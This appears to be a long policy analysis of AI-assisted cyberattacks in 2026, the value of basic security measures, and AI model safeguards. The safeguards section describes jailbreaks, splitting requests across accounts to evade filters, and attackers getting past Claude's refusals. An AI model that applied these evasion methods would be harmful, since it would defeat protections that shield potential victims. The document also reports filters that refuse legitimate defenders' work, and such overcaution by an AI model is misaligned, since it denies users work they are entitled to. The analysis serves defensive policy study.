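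Software makers issued patches at record rates during the summer of 2026, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September. One clue to why, which Martin mentions, is that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems in security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. If the best models can get in that way, attackers have little need for the newly discovered flaws that software makers were hurrying to patch.

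CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), which three NCSC officials published on 24 November, reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, the NCSC's name for Artex and similar tools. The agents tried to exploit all of a victim's internet-facing systems in quick succession. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some attacks caused outages and others gave the attackers a foothold. None of the weaknesses were new. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists the ones the NCSC named: passwords that programmers had left in code repositories, default passwords, missing login checks,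 badly configured systems, and weak points in the interfaces programs use to exchange data.

The NCSC attributed the change to speed, persistence and low cost. Attackers kept costs down by running the frameworks on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. According to Martin, the NCSC also found these attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

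Other agencies reported much the same within days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) links them to breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, which runs American university entrance tests. Google had similarly found in September that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

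The September and November observations are compatible, partly because the comparison with patches covered all attacks, while the "marked rise" was in AI-assisted ones. If a gang that used to break in by hand switches to Artex, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises but the total stays the same. Horne did warn in November that Britain faced an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but that sounds as much like a forecast as a count.

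### Whether attackers now use new flaws sooner

The work-averse model predicts that attackers will adopt new exploits sooner as exploits get cheaper. Mandiant's measure of the average time between a patch and the first attack did fall, reaching minus 7 days in 2025, meaning attacks began a week before the patch on average. But most of the decline happened too early for AI to have caused it.

The 2025 average is below zero, so it must include flaws that attackers used before a patch existed. A few such flaws can make the average negative even if most are exploited after the patch. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before its patch. The average is minus 7 days, even though attackers have not become faster at exploiting patched flaws. A fall in the average may therefore come from more zero-days or better detection of old ones, as well as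 from faster exploitation of flaws that are already public.

Newer evidence is thinner and comes from Darktrace, a company that sells security products. Jones (2026), who leads its threat research, wrote in July that exploitation often starts before a flaw has an entry in the public catalogues. Darktrace also saw automated attacks on a flaw called React2Shell within days of its disclosure, some using AI-written malware. Attackers broke into one vulnerable machine less than two minutes after it went online. That interval reflects how constantly automated programs scan the internet, not how long it took to build the exploit. Criminals attacked Log4Shell within hours of its disclosure in 2021, when no AI could have helped much.

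The other signs to look for were attackers using a larger share of known flaws and using several flaws in the same version of a program. There is no good recent data on either. The timing figures are consistent with the prediction but give it little support.

The attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that the cost of new exploits may be the wrong one to focus on. In Allodi and colleagues' model, an attacker who wants more victims has to pay for a new exploit. With an AI agent, he can instead search far more machines for old mistakes. That amounts to a rise in *θ*, the share of machines that his present methods can reach, which makes him wait longer before investing in something new. AI can therefore shorten this delay by making exploits cheaper or lengthen it by making searches easier, and so far attackers seem to have taken more advantage of the searching.

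GTG-1002 and an attacker who hit a healthcare organisation in Argentina both used flaws in web systems. The ShinyHunters affiliates began one break-in with a stolen token, and the NCSC's list consists largely of exposed passwords and faulty set-ups. Passwords and mistakes therefore matter at least as much in these cases as software flaws. A few publicised cases can't show what share of all break-ins begins each way. They also under-represent phishing, because agents that scan internet-facing systems attack machines directly rather than deceiving people. Phishing and other deception still dominated the losses that the insurer Resilience reported for the first half of 2026.

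### Which of the four effects dominates

| Case | What AI did | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 832 banned accounts | Wrote and disguised malware | Cheaper |
| GTG-1002 | Ran most stages of a break-in | Cheaper, arguably a new technique |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Stole access tokens from 40 companies | Cheaper |
| Vapor Panda | Attacked over 200 organisations in parallel | Cheaper |
| Chinese undergraduates | Searched for unknown flaws | Newly accessible |
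| Attacks seen in Italy | Carried out whole break-ins for less experienced attackers | Newly accessible |
| Live faked faces in identity checks | Impersonated a stranger on camera | New technique |

Most of the attackers in these cases could already break into networks, and AI made their attacks cheaper by letting them work faster and against more victims. The NCSC similarly found that the tools in the frameworks gave a typical attacker nothing they couldn't already get.

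The evidence for newly accessible attacks is growing but harder to interpret. Italy's agency said the frameworks let less experienced attackers reach a level that traditional hacking rarely achieved. CrowdStrike examined four groups that used AI agents, two with elaborate software around the model and two with simple software. It found that the groups with simple software also got into numerous organisations. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's conclusion that the main barrier to larger campaigns is the token budget (how much model use an attacker can pay for), not the engineering.

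In the Argentine case, according to Johnson, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without advising it on how to look. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. The attacker's prompt doesn't establish that he was a novice, because an expert who trusts his tools would type the same thing. Anthropic's skill grades have the same problem, since Claude worked them out from attackers' prompts and tool use. Anthropic concluded that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, so it is probably not a reliable sign of how much the attacker knows either.

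Some criminals still find the tools hard to use. Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors, and some were offering to work for free to learn. He is watching for hosted services that charge by use and run everything for the buyer, as ransomware gangs already do for their partners. If those appear, Schneier's emphasis on access will look much more convincing than it does now. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year.

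Carlini and colleagues predicted that AI would make it profitable to search stolen mailboxes for blackmail material and to attack software with few users, but the table contains no clear example of either. The closest case is Vapor Panda's, where agents made it worth trying every possible way into hundreds of organisations, which would once have taken too much labour. But Vapor Panda wanted access and information, and nobody has shown that criminals now make money from victims they used to ignore.

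### What the reports miss

That gap may reflect how attacks are reported more than which attacks occur. Newly profitable victims would mostly be small, and small businesses have little reason to report an attack and no security company to investigate it. Large victims can withhold details too. Greig (2026), *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

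Defenders notice the frameworks because they are noisy. A careful attacker who uses AI to search his own copy of a program for flaws, or to read files he has already stolen, leaves no sign on the victim's network. AI developers can see some of that work if he uses their service, but nobody sees it if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer. So the published cases probably exaggerate the share of AI-assisted attacks that are fast and clumsy.

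Investigators can also overestimate how much attackers use AI. Unless they obtain the attacker's own machine, as the FBI did with some Artex installations, they often have to infer AI use from an attack's speed and volume, and ordinary automated scripts can also be fast. Victims may prefer to blame AI for the same reason that TalkTalk blamed very clever criminals. Some attackers now build new malware for each victim, which makes it harder to tell whether ten break-ins are the work of ten groups or one.

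Growth figures are especially unreliable, because investigators get better at recognising attacks as they learn what to look for. If CrowdStrike recognised a third of agent attacks in September and two-thirds in October, after Artex became widely known, its counts of 45 and 126 would correspond to 135 and 189 real attacks, a rise of 40% rather than 180%. These recognition rates are invented, and if attackers were becoming stealthier, the real rise would be larger than the reported one. It is also unclear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. Vapor Panda alone targeted more than 200 organisations in the second half of October, so the 126 can't be a count of organisations targeted.

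## How much basic security measures prevent

Basic security measures should remove the exposed passwords, missing login checks and faulty set-ups that AI agents exploited in autumn 2026. It is hard to measure how much harm these measures prevent, because organisations choose whether to adopt them, and those that do are probably better run in other ways too.

### Which cost each measure raises

| Measure | What the attacker has to do instead | Effect on the attacker |
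|---|---|---|
| Prompt patching | Find another flaw, or strike sooner | Spreads the fixed cost of an exploit over fewer victims |
| Multi-factor login | Obtain the second proof of identity, or steal a session after login | Raises the variable cost of each account |
| Fewer exposed systems | Phish an employee or buy access | Raises the cost of getting in |
| Limited privileges | Take over more accounts before reaching anything valuable | Adds time and the risk of discovery |
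| Backups | Threaten to publish stolen data | Lowers income, not the cost of the attack |

Security measures that act on different stages of an attack multiply each other's effect. In Murray and colleagues' model, a ransomware gang without AI succeeds in 6.4% of its attempts on small companies. Halving its chance of success at any one step cuts that to 3.2%, and halving it at three steps cuts it to 0.8%. But the model assumes the gang gets only one try at each step. An AI agent that can retry at little expense will regain much of the lost success rate unless its failures alert someone.

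### Patching and exposure

If owners take 180 days to patch 90% of vulnerable machines, about 94% are still vulnerable after five days. If they instead patched half of the remaining machines every day, only 3% would still be vulnerable by then, and an attacker using the same exploit would find about a thirtieth as many victims.

Insurance records give some idea of how much basic measures help. *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Clients that patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to suffer an incident as those that didn't, but only 24% patched that fast. The largest difference was for "hardening", which means switching off unneeded features and replacing unsafe default settings. Clients that did this widely were nearly six times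 less likely to have an incident.

A company that patches within a week probably also has a competent IT department, which would account for some of the difference attributed to patching. Companies also fill in these forms when they apply for insurance, which gives them a reason to overstate their security.

Coalition, an insurer, avoids the second problem by scanning its customers' networks from outside. Its 2024 claims report found that customers with remote desktop (a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere) open to the internet were 2.5 times as likely to make a claim. Leaving it open is a well-known mistake, so those customers may well have made others. Customers with a certain Cisco firewall facing the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Carelessness is a weaker explanation there, because a careless firm seems less likely to buy a business firewall.

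### Multi-factor login

*How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023) studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. It estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of a takeover by 99.22%, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. With a 98.56% reduction, an attacker needs about 69 times as many leaked passwords to take over the same number of accounts.

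The figure for leaked passwords is the better evidence. Careful people choose stronger passwords and are also more likely to turn on a second check, but a strong password doesn't help once the attacker has it. The researchers worked with Microsoft, which sells the login system, but only an enormous error would change the conclusion.

A second login check works less well when the attacker makes more effort. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined over 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts. Codes sent by text message stopped all the automated attempts and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 90% of targeted attacks. The protection is therefore weakest against the method that AI has made much cheaper, a personal conversation that ends with the victim reading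 out a code. Passkeys replace the password with a key stored on the user's device, so there is no code to read out, and the NCSC now recommends them wherever possible.

For a whole company the benefit looks much smaller. Marsh McLennan's clients that required multi-factor login broadly were only 1.4 times less likely to have an incident, a reduction of about 29%. Both results can be right, because Microsoft's study covered individual accounts, while an intruder can get into a company through a single account without the second check, an unpatched server, or a stolen token of the kind the ShinyHunters affiliates used. Many clients in the comparison group probably also had multi-factor login on some of their systems, which would make the measured benefit smaller.

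### Backups and limited privileges

Ransomware gangs evidently think backups matter, since they try to destroy them. In *The Impact of Compromised Backups on Ransomware Outcomes* (2024), the security company Sophos surveyed almost 3,000 organisations that ransomware had hit. Attackers tried to destroy the backups in 94% of cases, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. Of the victims who lost their backups, 67% paid the ransom, compared with 36% of those who kept them. At these rates, a gang whose victims all kept their backups would need nearly twice as many victims to get the same number of payments as one whose victims all lost them.

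Some of that gap must be due to differences in the attackers' skill. An intruder skilled enough to reach the backups has probably also stolen more sensitive files, and the victim may be paying to keep those private.

There is less evidence on limiting privileges. Marsh McLennan's clients with tight control over administrators' accounts were nearly three times less likely to have an incident, though this may again partly reflect that those firms were better run. Limiting privileges makes an intruder who has got into an ordinary account take several more steps. It would have done little against the Lynx intruder, who had an administrator's stolen password within minutes, unless that account had also required a second proof of identity.

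### Cyber Essentials

*A decade of Cyber Essentials* (Anne W, 2024) describes the origins of Britain's certification scheme for basic security. The forerunner of the NCSC investigated attacks on several large organisations, all by capable attackers, and concluded that one or more of five technical controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The controls cover firewalls, secure settings, security updates, account access and malware protection. Since 2014, organisations with all five in place have been able to get a certificate, which some government contracts require.

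The headline result for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on cyber insurance. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister, Feryal Clark, presented this figure as proof that the scheme works. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, from a comparison of organisations that held the same policy with and without a certificate. That comparison is fairer than one between all insured firms, but neither figure comes from an experiment.

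Selection alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 10%, and that uncertified firms are half careful and half careless, so they claim in 5.5% of years on average. If only careful firms apply for certificates, certified firms would claim 82% less often, even if the certificate changed nothing. The five controls probably do have some effect, because having them is part of being careful, but the certificate adds little for firms that would have had them anyway.

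Insurance claims are also an imperfect count of attacks, because a small firm that got free cover with its certificate may forget it has it and not claim. An official evaluation in 2024 found that 85% of certified organisations said they understood cyber risks better, but that figure doesn't measure how often attackers broke in.

Low take-up limits the national effect of Cyber Essentials. In February 2024, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 61,430 certificates, up 20% on the year before. Even if each went to a different organisation, only about 1.2% of those eligible would be certified. In November 2026 the government announced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized businesses (DCMS, *New Government-backed cyber security protections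 could save UK businesses thousands*, 2026). If the discount leads many ordinary firms to join, comparing their claims before and after joining would be far more informative than the existing figures.

### Training people not to click

Phishing training has better evidence than the other measures because researchers have been able to assign it at random, but it has produced poor results. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Employees who clicked received one of several kinds of training on the spot, or none if they were in the control group.

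Failure rates differed by an average of only 1.7% between trained and untrained employees. They did not differ significantly by how recently people had taken the hospital's compulsory annual course. Most employees spent a minute or less on the training page. The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Under 2% fell for a message about updating an Outlook password, while about 31% fell for one about a change to the holiday policy.

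People who finished an interactive version of the training were 19% less likely to fall for later emails. But they had chosen to finish it, and conscientious employees are probably harder to fool anyway, so this comparison has the same selection problem even though the trial was randomised.

An earlier trial had worse results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training pages shown after a click made people somewhat more likely to fall for later emails, perhaps because the pages made them feel protected. But enough employees quickly used a button for reporting suspicious emails that the company could spot new campaigns early.

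For a company, the number of employees matters more than how much training reduces each person's chance of clicking a phishing link. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7%. The money is better spent on measures that limit what a criminal can do after the click.

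### The case for the basics, and a warning about it

Kris B and colleagues make the broadest claim for basic security measures. They wrote in November 2026 that nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". The agency is well placed to see attacks on Britain and has no product to sell. Its other figures are consistent with this claim. *AI Didn’t Create The UK’s Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 88% of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual review began with a flaw in an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote access service.

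Recent state-backed attacks also mostly exploited known flaws, according to the annual review. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believes states were behind about 75% of them. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, as saying that far too many significant incidents still happen because "the fundamentals are not in place".

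But the share of attacks that exploit a simple weakness is not the share that would disappear if everybody fixed it. In 2011 the British government said that at least 80% of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple best practice would avoid. Collier and Clayton warn that people often misread this as a promise that best practice would cut cybercrime by 80%. A blocked attacker may look for another method, as some of the thieves and hijackers in the displacement studies did. If *s* is the share of attacks that use simple weaknesses, and *m* the share of those attackers who would succeed some other way, then

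*reduction = s · (1 − m)*

If *s* is 80%, the reduction is 80% if nobody switches successfully and 40% if half do. "Nearly everything" in the NCSC's statement refers to *s*, and the agency cannot observe *m*.

The same problem affects the insurance figures. Suppose criminals successfully attack 100 of 10,000 firms each year, and 100 firms get certified. Without certification, those 100 firms would expect one successful attack a year between them, and a 92% reduction would cut that to 0.08. If the criminals attack uncertified firms instead, the certified firms are 92% safer, but the country still has 100 successful attacks a year. Each firm would have as much reason to patch as before, but the government could not justify subsidising patching on these grounds.

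Collier and Clayton wrote in 2022 that there was little evidence of any overall change in cybercrime despite years of effort. This is weaker evidence against basic security measures than it seems, because so few organisations had adopted them. There is also a reason to expect *m* to be lower for best practice than for a measure that blocks only one way in. Best practice covers all four of the common ways in, so a criminal who faces it has no close substitute and has to pay for something like a zero-day. This argument gets weaker as zero-days get cheaper.

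### What the basics do not stop

An organisation cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported. Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's test network, followed many best practices, but GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into it every time. Constantin reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no users.

KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the agency thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the NCSC's more demanding framework for essential services. It also expected such attacks to be detectable, which helps only organisations that monitor their networks. Limited privileges and backups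 still raise an attacker's costs after he gets in through an unknown flaw, so they may become more important relative to patching.

Defenders also have less time to patch than they used to, because attackers now exploit some flaws before the patch comes out. Even patching within hours, as the NCSC advises, may not be enough if the software has similar flaws that the patch doesn't cover. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe how Microsoft patched SharePoint, its file-sharing software, in 2025, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting one such flaw.

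Some equipment never gets patched. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in a widely used encryption library, and the fix was simple. But the library was also inside firewalls and industrial controllers, whose owners had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. Murphy and Stone say this took weeks, and never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, the NCSC advises replacing it or taking it offline, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside. That can mean replacing a hospital scanner or factory controller that still works well.

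### Organisations that are slow to update

Murphy and Stone write mainly about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which have old software, few security staff and slow procedures. They think only a small percentage of companies are like Google in having the money and people to respond, though most people arguing about whether AI favours attackers or defenders assume a defender of that kind. In a British government survey they cite, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

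Small firms that neglected basic security may have been making a reasonable bet. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost it £100,000, and that measures costing £1,000 a year would halve that chance. The measures would save £500 a year on average, so they aren't worth buying. If AI triples the chance of an attack, the saving rises to £1,500 and the firm should buy them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Murphy and Stone's point that such firms have relied on attackers having no reason to bother with them. Herley explains where all the attacks go in the same way, but from the attacker's side.

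Murphy and Stone don't expect the firms to adjust in time. Companies tend to raise their security spending only after an attack. If many are attacked at once, they will all want the same few security specialists. Even with enough staff, replacing old systems takes years. And part of the damage falls on customers whose data leaks, so firms leave it out of their own calculations.

Large companies can also fail at basic security. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, and within days patched the systems it knew about. One old web application kept running the flawed version. Attackers got in on 13 May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. By then the attackers had taken records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit years earlier had recommended that the company automate its patching and make an accurate list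 of its equipment, but it had done neither.

The same spring, the WannaCry worm spread through hundreds of thousands of computers, using a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months before. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, while the attackers collected about $250,000 in ransoms, or about $1 for every $16,000 of damage. An attack that earns very little can still do great harm to people who are late installing updates.

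### AI on the defender's side

Defenders have the same models as attackers, with the added advantages of having their own source code and deciding what software to run. A guest commentary published by RUSI compares the new AI tools to the hacking kits of the 2000s, which also caused alarm before serious organisations began using them to test their own security. It predicts that AI will at first expose flaws faster than some organisations can respond, and that defenders will then use the same tools to find flaws first.

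Software makers have issued fixes at record rates since June 2026, but installing a fix has usually taken longer than writing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, says makers fix 96.9% of the zero-days it reports before its deadline of about 90 days, according to Murphy and Stone.

More fixes can therefore leave some users worse off. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warns that AI will quickly uncover flaws that have built up over decades, and says organisations should prepare for a rush of urgent updates. A small IT team that could test and install 20 patches a month but received 60 would be 240 behind after six months. Each of those patches also shows attackers where the flaw was. Murphy and Stone reports that one of its two authors, working with Claude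 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, exploited several serious flaws within hours using little more than their public descriptions and the record of changes to the code.

Using AI to install the patches is harder than using it to attack, as David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers face technical problems and defenders political ones. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit works or the malware reports back. Defence often has no such signal, and AI does much worse without one, as the web agents in the Wiz and Irregular study showed.

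Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers, who can usually try again when an exploit fails. A patch that breaks the remote access system, or a firewall rule that stops the tills working, can do as much harm as an intruder. According to Martin, Chismon remarked that a company's board would see little difference between the two disasters, except that it can't reprimand an attacker. Somebody has to approve each risky action and answer for it.

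Chismon's objection is strongest for actions on live systems and much weaker for work that changes nothing. He suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports, and judging others by how far their effects reach and how easy they are to reverse. Making an equipment inventory easily passes that test, and Murphy and Stone think it would have found Equifax's forgotten application. Automatic updates for staff laptops probably pass too, since one broken laptop does little harm. The NCSC is building a more ambitious system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says organisations can't wait for agents to protect them.

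Companies that run their own old software have the most to gain from AI but the fewest people to set it up, and someone has to adapt the tools to each company's network. They benefit more easily when a provider does the work. For example, a small firm that keeps its email and files with a large cloud provider gets that provider's patches automatically, including patches for flaws that AI found.

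## How much safeguards in AI models prevent

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 for breaking into Zero Energy is for an attacker whose model has no safeguards. A criminal with an ordinary account also has to get past refusals and filters without losing the account, or find another model that will do. Safeguards deter him only if these extra steps make the attack not worth doing.

### Refusals, filters and bans

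Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a trick that gets round this training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which other AI models wrote prompts meant to trick a model into helping with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison favours Astra because the attacking models had aimed their prompts at earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra was not simply recognising tricks it had seen in training.

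If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average, compared with two or three against GPT-5.6 Sol. A real attacker learns from failures and can reuse a trick that works, so they would probably need fewer.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. At OpenAI, a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on hacking, and a slower AI model then blocks any answer it judges dangerous. Another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and pauses the output when a harmful answer seems likely. OpenAI's filters also block some work that both attackers and defenders do, such as large-scale searches for software flaws, unless the company has verified the user. Anthropic blocks requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive, according to Guru and colleagues.

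An attacker can evade checks on individual requests by splitting a job into innocent-looking pieces, perhaps across several accounts. Account monitoring looks for the overall pattern. When an OpenAI account crosses a risk threshold, automated systems and sometimes people review it. OpenAI may then switch the user to a more cautious version of the model, block access to the model's hacking abilities or ban the account.

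This kind of monitoring is difficult because the riskiest users do not stand out by the number or kind of techniques they ask about. Guru and colleagues also found that 80% of the 832 accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, so monitoring has to track what an agent does over many steps. The espionage group GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals and broke into a few of its roughly thirty targets before Anthropic's monitoring found the campaign in September 2025.

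Bans make refusals more effective by limiting how often an attacker can try. If a developer closes an account after five blocked requests, an attacker would get at least one request through before the ban 36% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 93% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures use the refusal rates in OpenAI's test and again assume that each try is independent. The attacker can open another account, though, so the number of bans is a poor measure of the number of attacks prevented.

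### Hours of expert effort

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, but that doing so had become harder. Experts needed about 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. The UK government described this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works for many different forbidden requests. The 40-fold figure covers only certain kinds of malicious request, and the strength of safeguards varied a good deal between models.

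If "several hours" means seven, and an expert costs $100 an hour, the newer model's safeguards cost $700 to beat and the older model's less than $20. But a universal jailbreak is a fixed cost, like an exploit, because the attacker can keep using it until the developer notices. Let *J* be the cost of finding the jailbreak and *m* the number of jobs it does before the developer blocks it. Let *R* be the cost of replacing a banned account and *k* the number of jobs an account does before a ban. The safeguards then add

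*B = J/m + R/k*

to the cost of each job. With a $700 jailbreak that lasts for 100 jobs and a $50 account that lasts for five, they add $17. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after two jobs and bans the account after every job, they add $400, although the jailbreak was no harder to find. Doubling *J* in the first case would raise the added cost only from $17 to $24. Developers therefore have good reason to invest in noticing jailbreaks quickly as well as in making them rare.

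Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's testers later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had given them, including when the model was acting as an agent.

OpenAI put far more effort into testing GPT-6 Astra. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a standard AI chip), not counting the computing used by the attacking models. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then took measures against them. Four outside companies also searched, with more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user gets, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria require that the model still does good work after the jailbreak, which is reasonable because an attacker gains little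 from a model that cooperates but writes broken code.

This suggests that Astra's safeguards are harder to beat than GPT-5.5's, but it can't establish that nobody will beat them. OpenAI doesn't claim that, and expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks. It tries to make finding one take a lot of time.

### Who gets fewer restrictions

Much legitimate security work looks like an attack. A penetration tester has to break into a client's network, and a factory may not want to stop production to fix a flaw without proof that someone could exploit it. Developers therefore relax the filters for security professionals who prove who they are.

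At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Target of two weeks, but currently longer |
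| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | No target |

Individuals have to show a government identity document, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Red Team applicants supply evidence such as testers' certificates or a redacted report of earlier work. The US government takes part in reviewing Specialized Access. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier.

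Anthropic has also used a stricter approach, giving a model only to chosen defenders. Under Project Glasswing, it offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

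OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on OpenAI's general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to models with extra training in hacking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and the Astra system card give the share of requests that the models carried out at each level. The first two rows are for GPT-6 Astra. The last row is for GPT-5.6 Sol, except for the Red figure, which is for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work.

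| Type of request | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that a flaw can be exploited | 2.4% | 92% | Not given |
| Playing the attacker in an authorised test | 7.4% | 76.9% | Not given |
| Advanced techniques, such as chaining exploits | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

An ordinary user who openly asks for an exploit almost never gets one. The figures don't measure how often users succeed when they disguise the request, as a criminal would.

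Given these figures, verified accounts are also very attractive to thieves, since taking one over moves a thief from 2.4% to 92%. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key since 1 September 2026, and Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login in every tier from 15 December. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* forbids approved customers from reselling or passing on their access, but OpenAI can enforce this only if it notices a violation.

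Google launched its version, Fairwind, on 2 September 2026 (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes it as a head start for defenders such as governments, hospitals and telephone companies. In July, Google had limited another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. It did not publish how it chose them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

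### What defenders pay

Many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In a first-hand example from AppSec Santa (2026), a security writer asked Claude to help analyse a worm that targeted Claude Code users, but Anthropic's filter blocked the request and pointed him to the verification programme.

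As refusals have improved, they have become a greater burden on unverified defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 5% of their requests for proof that a flaw could be exploited, and GPT-6 Astra carries out 2.4%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately wants and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security. Verification doesn't end the problem, since Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block permitted work.

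Some defenders can't easily get verified. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and produce recent evidence of its work. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because those customers might use the same abilities to attack.

Anthropic lets approved security companies use Claude on a customer's behalf if the companies' own staff review the results, but it does not yet accept applications for products in which customers give the model instructions. That could affect small firms that rely on security providers for most of their protection and would never apply for verification themselves.

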